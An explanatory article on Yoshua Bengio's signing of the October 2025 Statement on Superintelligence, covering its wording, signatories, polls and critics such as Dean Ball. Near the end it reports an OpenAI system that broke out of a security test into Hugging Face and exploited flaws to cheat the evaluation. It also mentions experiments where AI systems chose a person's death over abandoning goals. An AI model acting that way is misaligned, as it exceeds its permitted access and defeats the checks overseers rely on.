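# Yoshua Bengio and the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

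## What does the statement ask for, and who signed it?

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on building AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has campaigned since 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, published it on 22 October 2025 with more than 700 signatories.

The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and the most cited AI scientist in the world. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems.

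### The sentence and its gaps

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until two conditions hold: "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers "will" build it safely and keep it under control. The rest of the document is a short preamble in which FLI welcomes AI tools for health and prosperity, notes that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, and lists the worries this has raised, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

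The prohibition would cover development, so a company could not build such a system even if it kept the system off the market. Bloomberg Law's launch coverage, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), described a weaker demand, a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely".

Both conditions would have to hold at once before the prohibition could be lifted, so neither scientific consensus nor public support would be enough alone. Because the scientific condition uses the word "will", researchers would have to agree that developers will in fact build superintelligence safely. A proof that a safe design exists would not be enough if nobody expected companies to use it.

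The statement names no government, treaty or agency to enforce the prohibition, and no body to decide when scientists have reached a consensus. "Strong public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, in one country or in all of them. The statement also sets no measurable threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a score on a test, that would tell a regulator when a project had become an attempt at superintelligence. Lawmakers have since taken up the idea of a prohibition. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress.

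### Two definitions, and a confusion with AGI

The lack of a threshold would matter less if FLI had kept to one definition. In the preamble, superintelligence is AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), has AI that outperforms all humans "at most cognitive tasks". (FLI's page for the release now carries the date 27 March 2026, but the AFP news agency was already quoting from it on launch day.)

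The press release defines superintelligence more loosely than the statement's preamble does. It requires AI to outperform humans at "most" tasks rather than "essentially all", and it omits the word "significantly". An AI that beat every human at three tasks in five and failed at the others would meet only the press release's definition. The preamble's definition should take precedence because it is on the page people signed.

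Some reporters wrongly extended the statement's request to less capable AI. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported that the signatories wanted to halt artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about human level across most cognitive tasks. The statement does not ask for that and never uses the term AGI. An AFP report carried by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK, *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025), correctly explained that AGI would match human intellectual abilities while superintelligence would exceed them. On a plain reading, a company could build AGI and stop there without breaching the prohibition.

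Still, the confusion is understandable. Jon Wolfsthal, a signatory and former National Security Council official, wrote about "AGI" in the comment that Hardin published with the release. The distinction may also be hard to maintain in practice. If human-level systems can speed up AI research, superintelligence might follow AGI within months, and a regulator who waited for it to appear would be late. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) described the target as research that "could lead to" superintelligence. That goes beyond the statement's wording, but enforcement might end up covering such research.

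### The two letters of 2023

Bengio had signed two earlier public appeals about AI, both in 2023. FLI organised one of them, the pause letter of March 2023, which called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. FLI counts 31,810 signatories on its page *Take action*. The letter specified who should pause, for how long and which systems were covered, so anyone could check whether the laboratories complied. They did not comply, as CyberScoop reported at the 2025 launch in *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

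The other appeal came in May 2023 from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US research and advocacy nonprofit. Its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It called for no specific action, so nobody could be in breach of it. It did get attention from governments. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully.

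Like the pause letter, the 2025 statement calls for a halt, but one that lasts until conditions are met rather than for six months, and it isn't addressed to any laboratory or government. Its brevity and part of its purpose come from the CAIS statement. CAIS wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the severe risks seriously, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, and FLI's preamble reuses the phrase for the people "who oppose a rush to superintelligence". Common knowledge is a fact that everyone knows and that everyone knows the others know. The reasoning, as CAIS put it in 2023, was that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks; a long list of names makes it easier.

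The vagueness of the 2025 text is less of a defect for that purpose, because including an enforcement plan would have lost signatures. But the statement still calls for a policy, and the pause letter is the relevant precedent for how companies respond to such calls.

### The signatories

FLI sought a broad range of signatories. The AI scientists who signed included Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao. Hardin counted five Nobel laureates at launch: Hinton, Daron Acemoğlu, Beatrice Fihn, John C. Mather and Frank Wilczek. By the end of the month, FLI counted eight in its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

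The political signatories made the headlines. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the same statement as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. So did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. FLI's newsletter also reports seven former members of Congress from both parties, and SiliconANGLE found three members of the European Parliament on the list.

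Religious signatories include the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the papal adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti. Signatories from business include Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson of Virgin, and those from the arts include Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Kate Bush and will.i.am. Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, also signed, and most newspapers led their coverage with them.

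Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the CAIS statement in May 2023. The leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta did not sign the October 2025 statement, according to *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, a newsletter item reposted by the library blog Stephen's Lighthouse. That is a weak source, but the Future of Life Institute's own newsletter is consistent with it. The only company executives the institute named there were Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, and it would surely have mentioned Altman if he had signed. The absence of xAI's leadership is also a change, since its founder, Elon Musk, had signed the pause letter.

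Agreeing that extinction deserves priority committed a chief executive to little, whereas the 2025 text would prohibit something that several of these companies had said they meant to build. A few of their employees signed anyway. Leo Gao of OpenAI was on the list at launch, and FLI's newsletter soon reported signatures from researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### How many people signed

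The number of signatures rose quickly from about 700 at launch. FLI advertised more than 15,000 the same day, and Turning Point USA, the conservative youth organisation, reported more than 29,000 later that week. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 in its newsletter. FLI's October newsletter gives "over 65,000" in the headline and "almost 65,000" in the text.

After that, FLI's own totals differ across its November newsletter, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), the list of open letters on its main website, and the statement's separate site.

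| When | Signatures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Just over a month after launch | More than 120,000 | Future of Life Institute, November newsletter |
| Early December 2025 | 106,385 | Future of Life Institute, list of open letters |
| February 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, list of open letters |
| June 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, list of open letters |
| July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute, statement's own site |

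The July figure includes 5,000 names from a parallel petition by Ekō, an online campaigning group, so partner petitions do not obviously account for the higher totals. FLI may have removed duplicates and unverified names, since it says it runs such checks on all published signatures. The counter on the statement's site may also have stopped updating, since 71,390 is about what one would expect in early November 2025, a few days after the count stood near 65,000. Both explanations are guesses. "More than 70,000" is safe to cite, but FLI's figure of 134,015 is not settled.

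### What Americans told the pollsters

In the same week, FLI released a US survey that bears directly on the statement's condition of public buy-in. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" close to the statement's preamble, meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also rated possible benefits and risks, so the results show the views of people who had just spent some minutes on the subject.

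FLI put three numbers at the front of its own write-up, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025):

- 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or only once it is safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the split: 30% chose never and 34% chose development only after confirmation of control and safety. (FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher, as Transformer discloses.)
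- 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, with 12% opposed. Respondents could back several approaches, and a separate 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe.
- 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

Max Tegmark, then FLI's president, turned the last of these into a slogan for the press release, "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the survey does not support it. The 95% is evidently everyone who did not choose "as quickly as possible", including people who were content for companies to carry on. Bryson Gillette classed 16% of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI, meaning they wanted development either at full speed or through normal business processes. Without the 5% who wanted full speed, that leaves about 11% who had no objection to business as usual, yet Tegmark's figure includes them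 as opponents. It also includes the 16% whom the firm called ambiguous and a few per cent who fell into no category.

The survey question closest to the issue of racing was about competition with other countries, which 59% called a good reason to develop superhuman AI. A defensible version of Tegmark's claim would be that nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose building superintelligence under present conditions and about one in six favour it.

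That is still far from strong public buy-in, and better-informed people were warier. Bryson Gillette quizzed respondents on what current AI can do, and 72% of high scorers were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. But people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to development, as were people who work in technology.

For *New Poll* (2026), FLI surveyed 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The rise from 64% in FLI's earlier poll is probably not a trend, because the later survey sampled likely voters instead of all adults and made them choose between pairs of opposing statements, which leaves less room for answers in between.

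## What did Bengio say when he signed, and why did he sign?

Bengio wrote a four-sentence comment to go with his signature, and FLI put it ahead of every other signatory's in the launch release. In it he described what people would have to do before they could safely build superintelligence, but he did not mention the prohibition.

### The comment in the release

Hardin quotes Bengio's opening forecast in full. It says that frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, "could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within just a few years". This is a milder claim than it may look in a press release about superintelligence, because a system that beat most people at most tasks could still lose to specialists in their own fields. Seven weeks earlier, in *The future of AI* (2025), his slides for a European Systemic Risk Board conference, Bengio had defined AGI as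 at least human-level on all cognitive tasks and superintelligence as the next step, "superior to all humans". By these definitions, the system in his forecast need not even be AGI, so the forecast is not evidence that he expected superintelligence within a few years.

Bengio then said that these advances could help solve major global problems but also carry significant risks. Among the other signatories, Stephen Fry said there was "simply no need" to reach for superintelligence, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary".

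His third sentence corresponds to the statement's scientific condition. He wrote that to "safely advance toward superintelligence", researchers must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or malicious use. This is stricter than the statement in one respect, because it would rule out a perfectly controllable AI that could still do terrible harm for whoever controlled it. It is looser in another, because it requires only that researchers know how to design a safe system, while the statement requires a broad consensus that companies will build one.

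The last sentence, that the public needs "a much stronger say", corresponds to the condition of public buy-in, but again only loosely, because people can take part in a decision without approving of the result. A narrow referendum vote for superintelligence, for example, would give the public a say but would hardly amount to strong buy-in.

### The missing word

Bengio also left the word "prohibition" out of his Bluesky post that day (Bengio, 2025). He wrote that moving forward safely would require "robust technical guardrails" and a much stronger say for the public. He linked to the statement's website but did not mention that he had signed or what the signatories wanted.

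Bengio's signature suggests that he supported the prohibition, and it is better evidence of his views than the wording of his post. The statement is a single sentence with "prohibition" near the start, so he can't have overlooked it. On 22 September he had also announced that he was one of more than 200 prominent figures behind a global call for AI "red lines", firm limits that nobody may cross, which he described as essential to prevent unacceptable risks.

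The comment suggests that he saw the prohibition as temporary, and superintelligence as something people might one day build safely. Stuart Russell took a similar view in the same release, saying the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Russell's view differs considerably from Fry's, although both men signed the same text.

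The prohibition was also not Bengio's main message that autumn. On 10 October he posted about his "sincere conviction that technical solutions are possible", and on 30 October he said he was optimistic about finding them. In early November he promoted compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, modelled on the nuclear industry's. He does not appear to have posted about the statement again in the month after he signed it.

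### An op-ed on unreleased AI

On the day of the launch, TIME published *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, an article by Bengio and Charlotte Stix, a governance researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Bengio and Stix (2025) warned about internal deployment, a company's use of its own AI systems inside the company, often before the public knows they exist. In his summary on Bluesky, Bengio said that the practice carried serious risks and that transparency and effective public oversight were essential to managing them.

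That April, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies would deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. Part of the concern is that a company can use its best model for AI research, build a better model from the results, and then have that model continue the research. In its summary of the report, Apollo Research contrasts the lack of rules for internal deployment with the chemical, biological, nuclear and aviation industries, where regulators control how firms handle dangerous products whether or not they go on sale.

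The statement does not provide for the transparency and oversight discussed in the op-ed. A prohibition on development would depend on both, because a regulator who watched only the products on the market could miss a breach. Transparency and oversight would also be worth having without a prohibition.

### How he changed his mind

Bengio came to these worries late. He told the journalist Garrison Lovely, who published the transcript in his newsletter Obsolete, that he began graduate school in 1985 and fell in love with the idea of building intelligent machines. For most of the time since, he played down colleagues' warnings. In his 2026 letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he blamed "motivated reasoning", saying he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He used to tell himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote and that somebody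 else would deal with them in time.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, ended that. The speed of the field's progress alarmed him. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he recalled that the systems he was playing with would have sounded like science fiction a few years before. By 2026 he was also stressing that nobody knew how to control such systems. He gives a personal reason too, telling Fortune (2026) that the problem "exploded in my face thinking about my children" and whether they would have a future.

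The main points of Bengio's later account, his surprise at the pace of AI and his change of opinion, were already in what he said in March 2023, when he signed FLI's pause letter. *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, published by Mila, the Montreal AI institute he founded, quotes him citing an "unexpected acceleration" and adding, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". This earlier record is useful because people tend to tidy up such stories in hindsight, and Bengio wrote the 2026 letter to persuade AI company staff to follow his example.

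In his September 2023 essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio said the pause would give people time to examine the risks to democracy and humanity and to establish regulation. He also thought countries could agree on an AI treaty, as they had on nuclear weapons. Between the call for a pause and the essay, he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, where his name comes second, after Hinton's.

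Bengio used his strongest language from that year in the interview with Lovely, who recorded it in autumn 2023 and released it in 2024. They were discussing Google co-founder Larry Page, who has reportedly welcomed digital minds as the next stage of evolution. Bengio said he feared someone would build machines that were superior to people and cared about "what they want" instead of what people want. He called this "playing dice with humanity's future" and said it "should be criminalized, like we criminalize cloning of humans".

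The rule Bengio proposed to Lovely includes criminal penalties, which the 2025 statement does not mention. His rule would outlaw superior machines with aims of their own, whereas the statement would prohibit a level of ability whatever the machine's aims. An extremely capable system with no goals would be legal under his rule, but under the statement nobody could build it until both conditions held. This difference helps explain how he could sign a prohibition and still talk about advancing toward superintelligence. He objected mainly to machines with their own aims, and he thought there might be a kind without them.

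In interviews, Bengio has cited geo-engineering, large-scale intervention in the climate, as a technology that people held back from because the possible harm was so uncertain. When a TIME interviewer mentioned human cloning as well, he added bioweapons, which he said states avoid using because a virus could mutate and infect their own people. The bioweapons precedent is encouraging only if governments believe that superintelligence would be as dangerous to its owner as to everyone else.

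### The 1% argument

Three weeks before the launch, Bengio explained his caution to The Wall Street Journal by saying that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of a lesser catastrophe such as the destruction of democracies, is "not acceptable" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, 2025). He expected major risks within five to ten years. But he said in the same interview that people should feel the urgency "in case it's just three years" (The Independent, *'Godfather of AI' warns again that it could lead to the end of humanity*, 2025).

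Bengio used the 1% as an illustration, not an estimate. The reasoning is that a small probability of an enormous loss can outweigh a large and likely gain. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people means 80 million deaths on average, which is about the population of Germany. If B is the gain from building superintelligence now and L is the loss in a catastrophe, going ahead is worthwhile on average only if 0.99 × B is greater than 0.01 × L, so the gain must exceed 1/99 of the value of everything humanity could lose. Since the prohibition could be lifted later, B is only the value of having superintelligence sooner.

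The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **Waiting is safer.** If one country holds back while a rival carries on, the risk may hardly fall at all. The argument supports a prohibition that binds everyone much better than it supports restraint by one company or one government.
- **The probability really is as high as 1%.** Nobody can measure it. Bengio pointed to experiments in which AI systems, given no option except to abandon their goals or cause a person's death, sometimes chose the death. Researchers constructed those dilemmas deliberately, so the results show that such behaviour is possible and say little about how often it would occur in normal use.
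- **The catastrophe is bad enough.** Bengio's category includes the loss of democracy as well as extinction. A wider category makes a 1% chance easier to believe, but the arithmetic above is for extinction, and a catastrophe that people could recover from would not justify the same strictness.
- **Some level of risk is low enough.** Bengio has never said clearly what that level is. In 2023 he told TIME that he couldn't bring the risks to zero and that cutting them "by a factor of 10" would be worth doing. If the risk were 10%, a tenfold cut would leave exactly the 1% that he later called unacceptable.

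The last of these matters most for the statement. In his 2026 letter Bengio went further and wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, that would make the scientific condition impossible to meet, since no scientist can prove the chance of disaster is zero. He probably means nobody should accept a risk they could avoid by waiting or by choosing a safer design. That reading fits his other remarks, but it doesn't specify how safe a system must be.

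In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast on global risks, Bengio granted that nobody, himself included, could guarantee that the companies' current safety methods would fail. "But that's not the bar that is sufficient for me," he said. By that standard, the burden of proof is on developers to show that their systems are safe, as it is in the statement.

But the argument alone doesn't justify a prohibition. In the Wall Street Journal interview, Bengio used it to call for independent reviews of companies' safety practices, and he urged corporate customers to demand evidence that the AI they use is trustworthy. Someone who thought such checks could make superintelligence safe enough would have no reason to prohibit it. The case for a prohibition also needs the premise that no existing method can make superintelligence safe enough. Bengio's comment in the release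 implies this premise, because he described safe design as something researchers had yet to work out.

### His ties to the organiser

Bengio had a financial connection to FLI when he signed. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal, with $30 million. FLI and its co-founder Jaan Tallinn were among its first funders. LawZero aims to develop "non-agentic" AI, which makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a check on other companies' systems.

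FLI's funding is unlikely to explain why Bengio signed. He signed its pause letter more than two years before LawZero existed, and he also signed a statement from a different organisation, the Center for AI Safety. It is at least as likely that FLI funded him because they already agreed. Still, he is not an outsider to FLI, and reporters who quote his support for its campaign ought to mention the funding.

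Bengio also has an interest unrelated to funding. His laboratory, LawZero, works on safe designs, and it would become much more important if governments prohibited superintelligence until scientists agreed on a safe way to build it. LawZero has no shareholders, and Bengio may well have founded it because he believed the argument. But he hopes to help meet the scientific condition, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether anyone can meet it.

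Some of his colleagues signed too. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* (2025) found many LawZero contributors on the list, along with members of Mila and its president, Valérie Pisano. They signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit either institution. The signatures show that Bengio had support among the people he works with, but they are weak evidence of wider scientific agreement, since people who share his concerns are more likely to join his laboratory.

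## What did critics object to, and how did supporters answer?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made the objection that drew the most replies. He called the statement counterproductive and silly. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours, reports that Ball considers some form of superintelligence very likely within 20 years. But Ball worries about how a government would enforce the prohibition.

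### Who would be allowed to build it?

Ball objects to the scientific condition. He argues that researchers can't establish that a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one and testing it under tight restrictions, so governments that ban building it would have to exempt somebody. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his term for the result, a "sanctioned venue and institution", which a consortium of governments would control. To Ball this sounded like the "worst possible way to build superintelligence", because governments that already have armies and police would gain a monopoly on the most powerful technology ever made.

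Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed the argument and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), a blog post by signatory Zvi Mowshowitz, includes the exchange that followed. In it, Ball says he is concerned about the "until proven safe" part because he can't see how existing research could proceed under it. He says he would have kept quiet if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had thought the conditions were a concession to people like Ball.

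The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of values, arguing that people can first show each other how many of them care and draw up plans afterwards. He also asked why Ball's global body would be worse than doing nothing. Max Tegmark of FLI compared the statement to calls for a ban on child labour, which he said campaigners were right to make before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to implement.

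Ball is right, because one country can ban child labour and protect its own children, but a national ban on superintelligence protects nobody if another country builds it. Tegmark's comparison does support the narrower point that people may call for a policy before they have a plan for it, and the common knowledge defence depends only on that point. But the Center for AI Safety created common knowledge in 2023 without calling for any policy. FLI chose to call for one, so critics can fairly ask what it would involve.

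### A worked-out version

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, have since offered an answer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the statement and describe what its prohibition could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforced these rules on everyone:

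- Nobody may train an AI with more than 10^24 FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations the training takes.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.
- Research that would make AI more capable at the same scale of training, or would make cheating easier, is illegal.

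The halt could last for decades. The plan avoids the monopoly Ball feared because it has no official laboratory that builds superintelligence on everyone's behalf. It also answers the complaint that nobody could turn the statement into rules.

Some of Ball's other concerns remain. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though less than they expect from the present course, and that people would lose some of the benefits of better AI. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist. The limit is low enough that it would be illegal to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24) again, although people could keep using existing models.

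Mowshowitz had argued that if superintelligence is as distant as some critics believe, no reasonable version of the prohibition would much affect AI development for the next few years. MIRI's version, a treaty, would affect it immediately, because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and the researchers chose a cautious limit. "Stop AI" reasonably describes what the treaty would do to new general-purpose models, though it is a poor description of the statement itself.

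The remaining problem is how scientists could agree that a superintelligence is safe if nobody may build one. One supporter told Ball that developers can prove safety in advance. Mowshowitz, another supporter, disagreed and said that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Scientists could still experiment on weaker systems, but they would need good reason to think the results apply to much stronger ones. So Ball has identified a reason the prohibition might last a very long time, but he hasn't shown that building first and testing afterwards is safer.

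Bengio shares some of Ball's fear of concentrated power. In an essay from before the statement, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he insisted that no single person, company or government should be able to abuse the power of AGI. He proposed licensing and a treaty to address this risk.

### Writing superintelligence into law

In a November 2025 debate with Tegmark, published as Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball argued that a ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any definition would cover systems people want. He imagined a GPT-7 that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences and outdone every human at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous.

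The US bill of September 2026 supports his point. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. This threshold is much lower than the one in the statement's preamble, so the bill would prohibit AGI and Ball's GPT-7. A prosecutor could argue that it also covers some systems already on sale.

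The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to deceive humans, which existing chatbots have. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison. The ban would be permanent, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, so no scientific consensus or public vote would lift it. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress, but it is a real attempt to draft a ban, and it goes well beyond what the signatories asked for.

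Tegmark proposed leaving superintelligence undefined. Legislators would instead list the harms society won't accept, such as the overthrow of the government or help with biological weapons, and companies would have to show that their systems won't cause those harms.

Ball replied that the list would grow. He said he wouldn't be particularly concerned about the results if the Supreme Court justices voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. But a panel of trade unions and other interested groups, he said, might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He had talked to many of the first signatories and found that their reasons for signing ranged from national security to workers' livelihoods to religious ideas of human dignity.

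Ball was talking about a regulator, but his point also applies to the statement's condition of public buy-in. People could withhold support over jobs or religion even if scientists were satisfied about safety. Whether that is a defect depends on whether one thinks the public should decide such things, and most signatories evidently think it should.

### Is it a ban?

By this stage of the debate, Tegmark was defending a different proposal from the one in the statement. Ball asked whether he now wanted a licensing regime instead of a ban, and Tegmark said his idea was "very much inspired by how we do it for other tech". In his closing remarks, Ball correctly observed that Tegmark had spent little time on the statement's text.

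The signatories had disagreed from the start about whether the proposal was a ban. In the launch release, Russell denied that it was a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, but Hardin quotes Tegmark as saying that "experts want to ban it".

The difference matters most to a company with good evidence that its system is safe. Under a licensing law, it could take the evidence to a regulator and get permission. Under the statement, it would have to wait for broad scientific agreement and strong public support, and it could not bring about either by itself. Russell's description fits licensing better than it fits the statement he signed. The statement asks for a moratorium in the usual sense, a halt that ends at some point, but doesn't set a date.

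The wording also affects who will join. Ball said he would have been open, depending on the details, to a statement about the guarantees AI companies should give for their models. The word "ban" provoked his "visceral negative reaction". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, responded similarly to the Sanders bill. He credited the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

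Tegmark told Ball that the vagueness was deliberate, "not a bug, but a feature". He argued that once enough people have said they want some restriction, politicians will have a reason to work out the details with experts. This is the common knowledge defence again, and it is reasonable but limited. The signature total combines people who want licensing with people who want a ban, so a legislator can't tell from it how many want each.

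### Has any technology met such conditions?

A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met the two conditions, and offered fire, the printing press and cars as examples that had not. Ball made a more careful version of this point to Shapira. He said that people in the United States build a technology, learn from using it, settle the harms in court and then turn their experience into standards. Regulators who write the standards first tend to write unrealistic ones. They also don't usually ask anyone to prove a negative. The aviation regulator requires evidence that a plane's parts, down to the metal in the turbine blades, conform to technical standards, rather than proof that the plane won't crash.

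Tegmark answered that many industries have to show safety in advance. A drug company measures benefits and side effects in clinical trials, and independent experts decide whether it may sell the drug. He said a nuclear company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building a reactor.

None of these precedents goes as far as the statement. Drug companies make a drug and give it to people before anyone approves it. Reactor licensing comes closest because it precedes construction, but engineers can do the calculation only because they know a great deal about reactors. In all three industries, an agency decides case by case, without requiring broad scientific agreement or strong public support.

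The critics are right about the history. Tegmark replies that learning from mistakes worked for fire and cars because people could survive the mistakes, and that society already makes exceptions where they could not. For example, nobody is allowed to buy a hydrogen bomb, even if they promise to be careful. If mistakes with superintelligence would also be unsurvivable, an unusually high bar is appropriate.

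Ball put the chance that AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments do nothing. Even Ball's figure may be too high. The nuclear rule of one meltdown in 10,000 years allows a 0.01% chance each year, and an AI takeover would be far worse than a meltdown. The comparison is rough because Ball was not giving a yearly rate, but someone who accepts his figure and the nuclear rule should want the risk from superintelligence to be much lower than 0.01%.

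Ball also told 80,000 Hours that by regulating early we might "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". His example in the debate was the US drug regulator, whose trials average results over large groups even though many diseases turn out to need treatment tailored to the patient. This is a good argument for rules that are easy to revise, and the statement's conditions are not easy to revise.

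### Is the danger real, and is it the right one?

Other critics doubt that there is anything to prohibit. Bengio's fellow Turing laureate Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed Bengio and Tegmark at the Munk Debate of June 2023, as Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* records. The motion, which The Hub gives in full, was that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". The debate took place more than two years before the statement, so it was not a response to it. LeCun was directly challenging Bengio's own judgement, whereas Ball's objections concern the text and how governments would carry it out, and would apply whoever had signed.

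A more recent sceptic is Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the social impact of AI at Stanford. His article *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Persuasion in July 2026, responds to the campaigner Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty, but much of it applies to the statement too. Kaplan argues in the subtitle that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist". However, many countries ban the cloning of human beings, which nobody is known to have done.

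His other arguments are better. He says intelligence is a range of skills, not a single quantity, so no test can separate superintelligent systems from the rest. That makes enforcement difficult but not hopeless. In October 2025 a group including Bengio and Tegmark proposed a measure of AGI that compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas, though nobody has an equivalent for superintelligence. Marketing AI Institute reports that GPT-4 scored 27% on the AGI measure and GPT-5 scored 57%.

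Kaplan also says that self-improvement always reaches a limit. For example, no browser can fetch a page before the user asks for it. But the limit might be far above human ability. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, which replies to a similar argument by Ball, argues that an AI would only have to be better than people to be dangerous, not all-powerful.

Finally, Kaplan argues that computers have no goals of their own, and that a superintelligence would wait for instructions. He wrote this a day after the news that an OpenAI system had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He noted that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the system to attempt advanced attacks, and that the system then finished its task and reported the results.

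But by Kaplan's own account, the system worked out by itself that Hugging Face's collection of security programs might help, and it used flaws in both companies' systems to "cheat the evaluation". Although this is far from wanting to rule the world, the system did more than wait for instructions.

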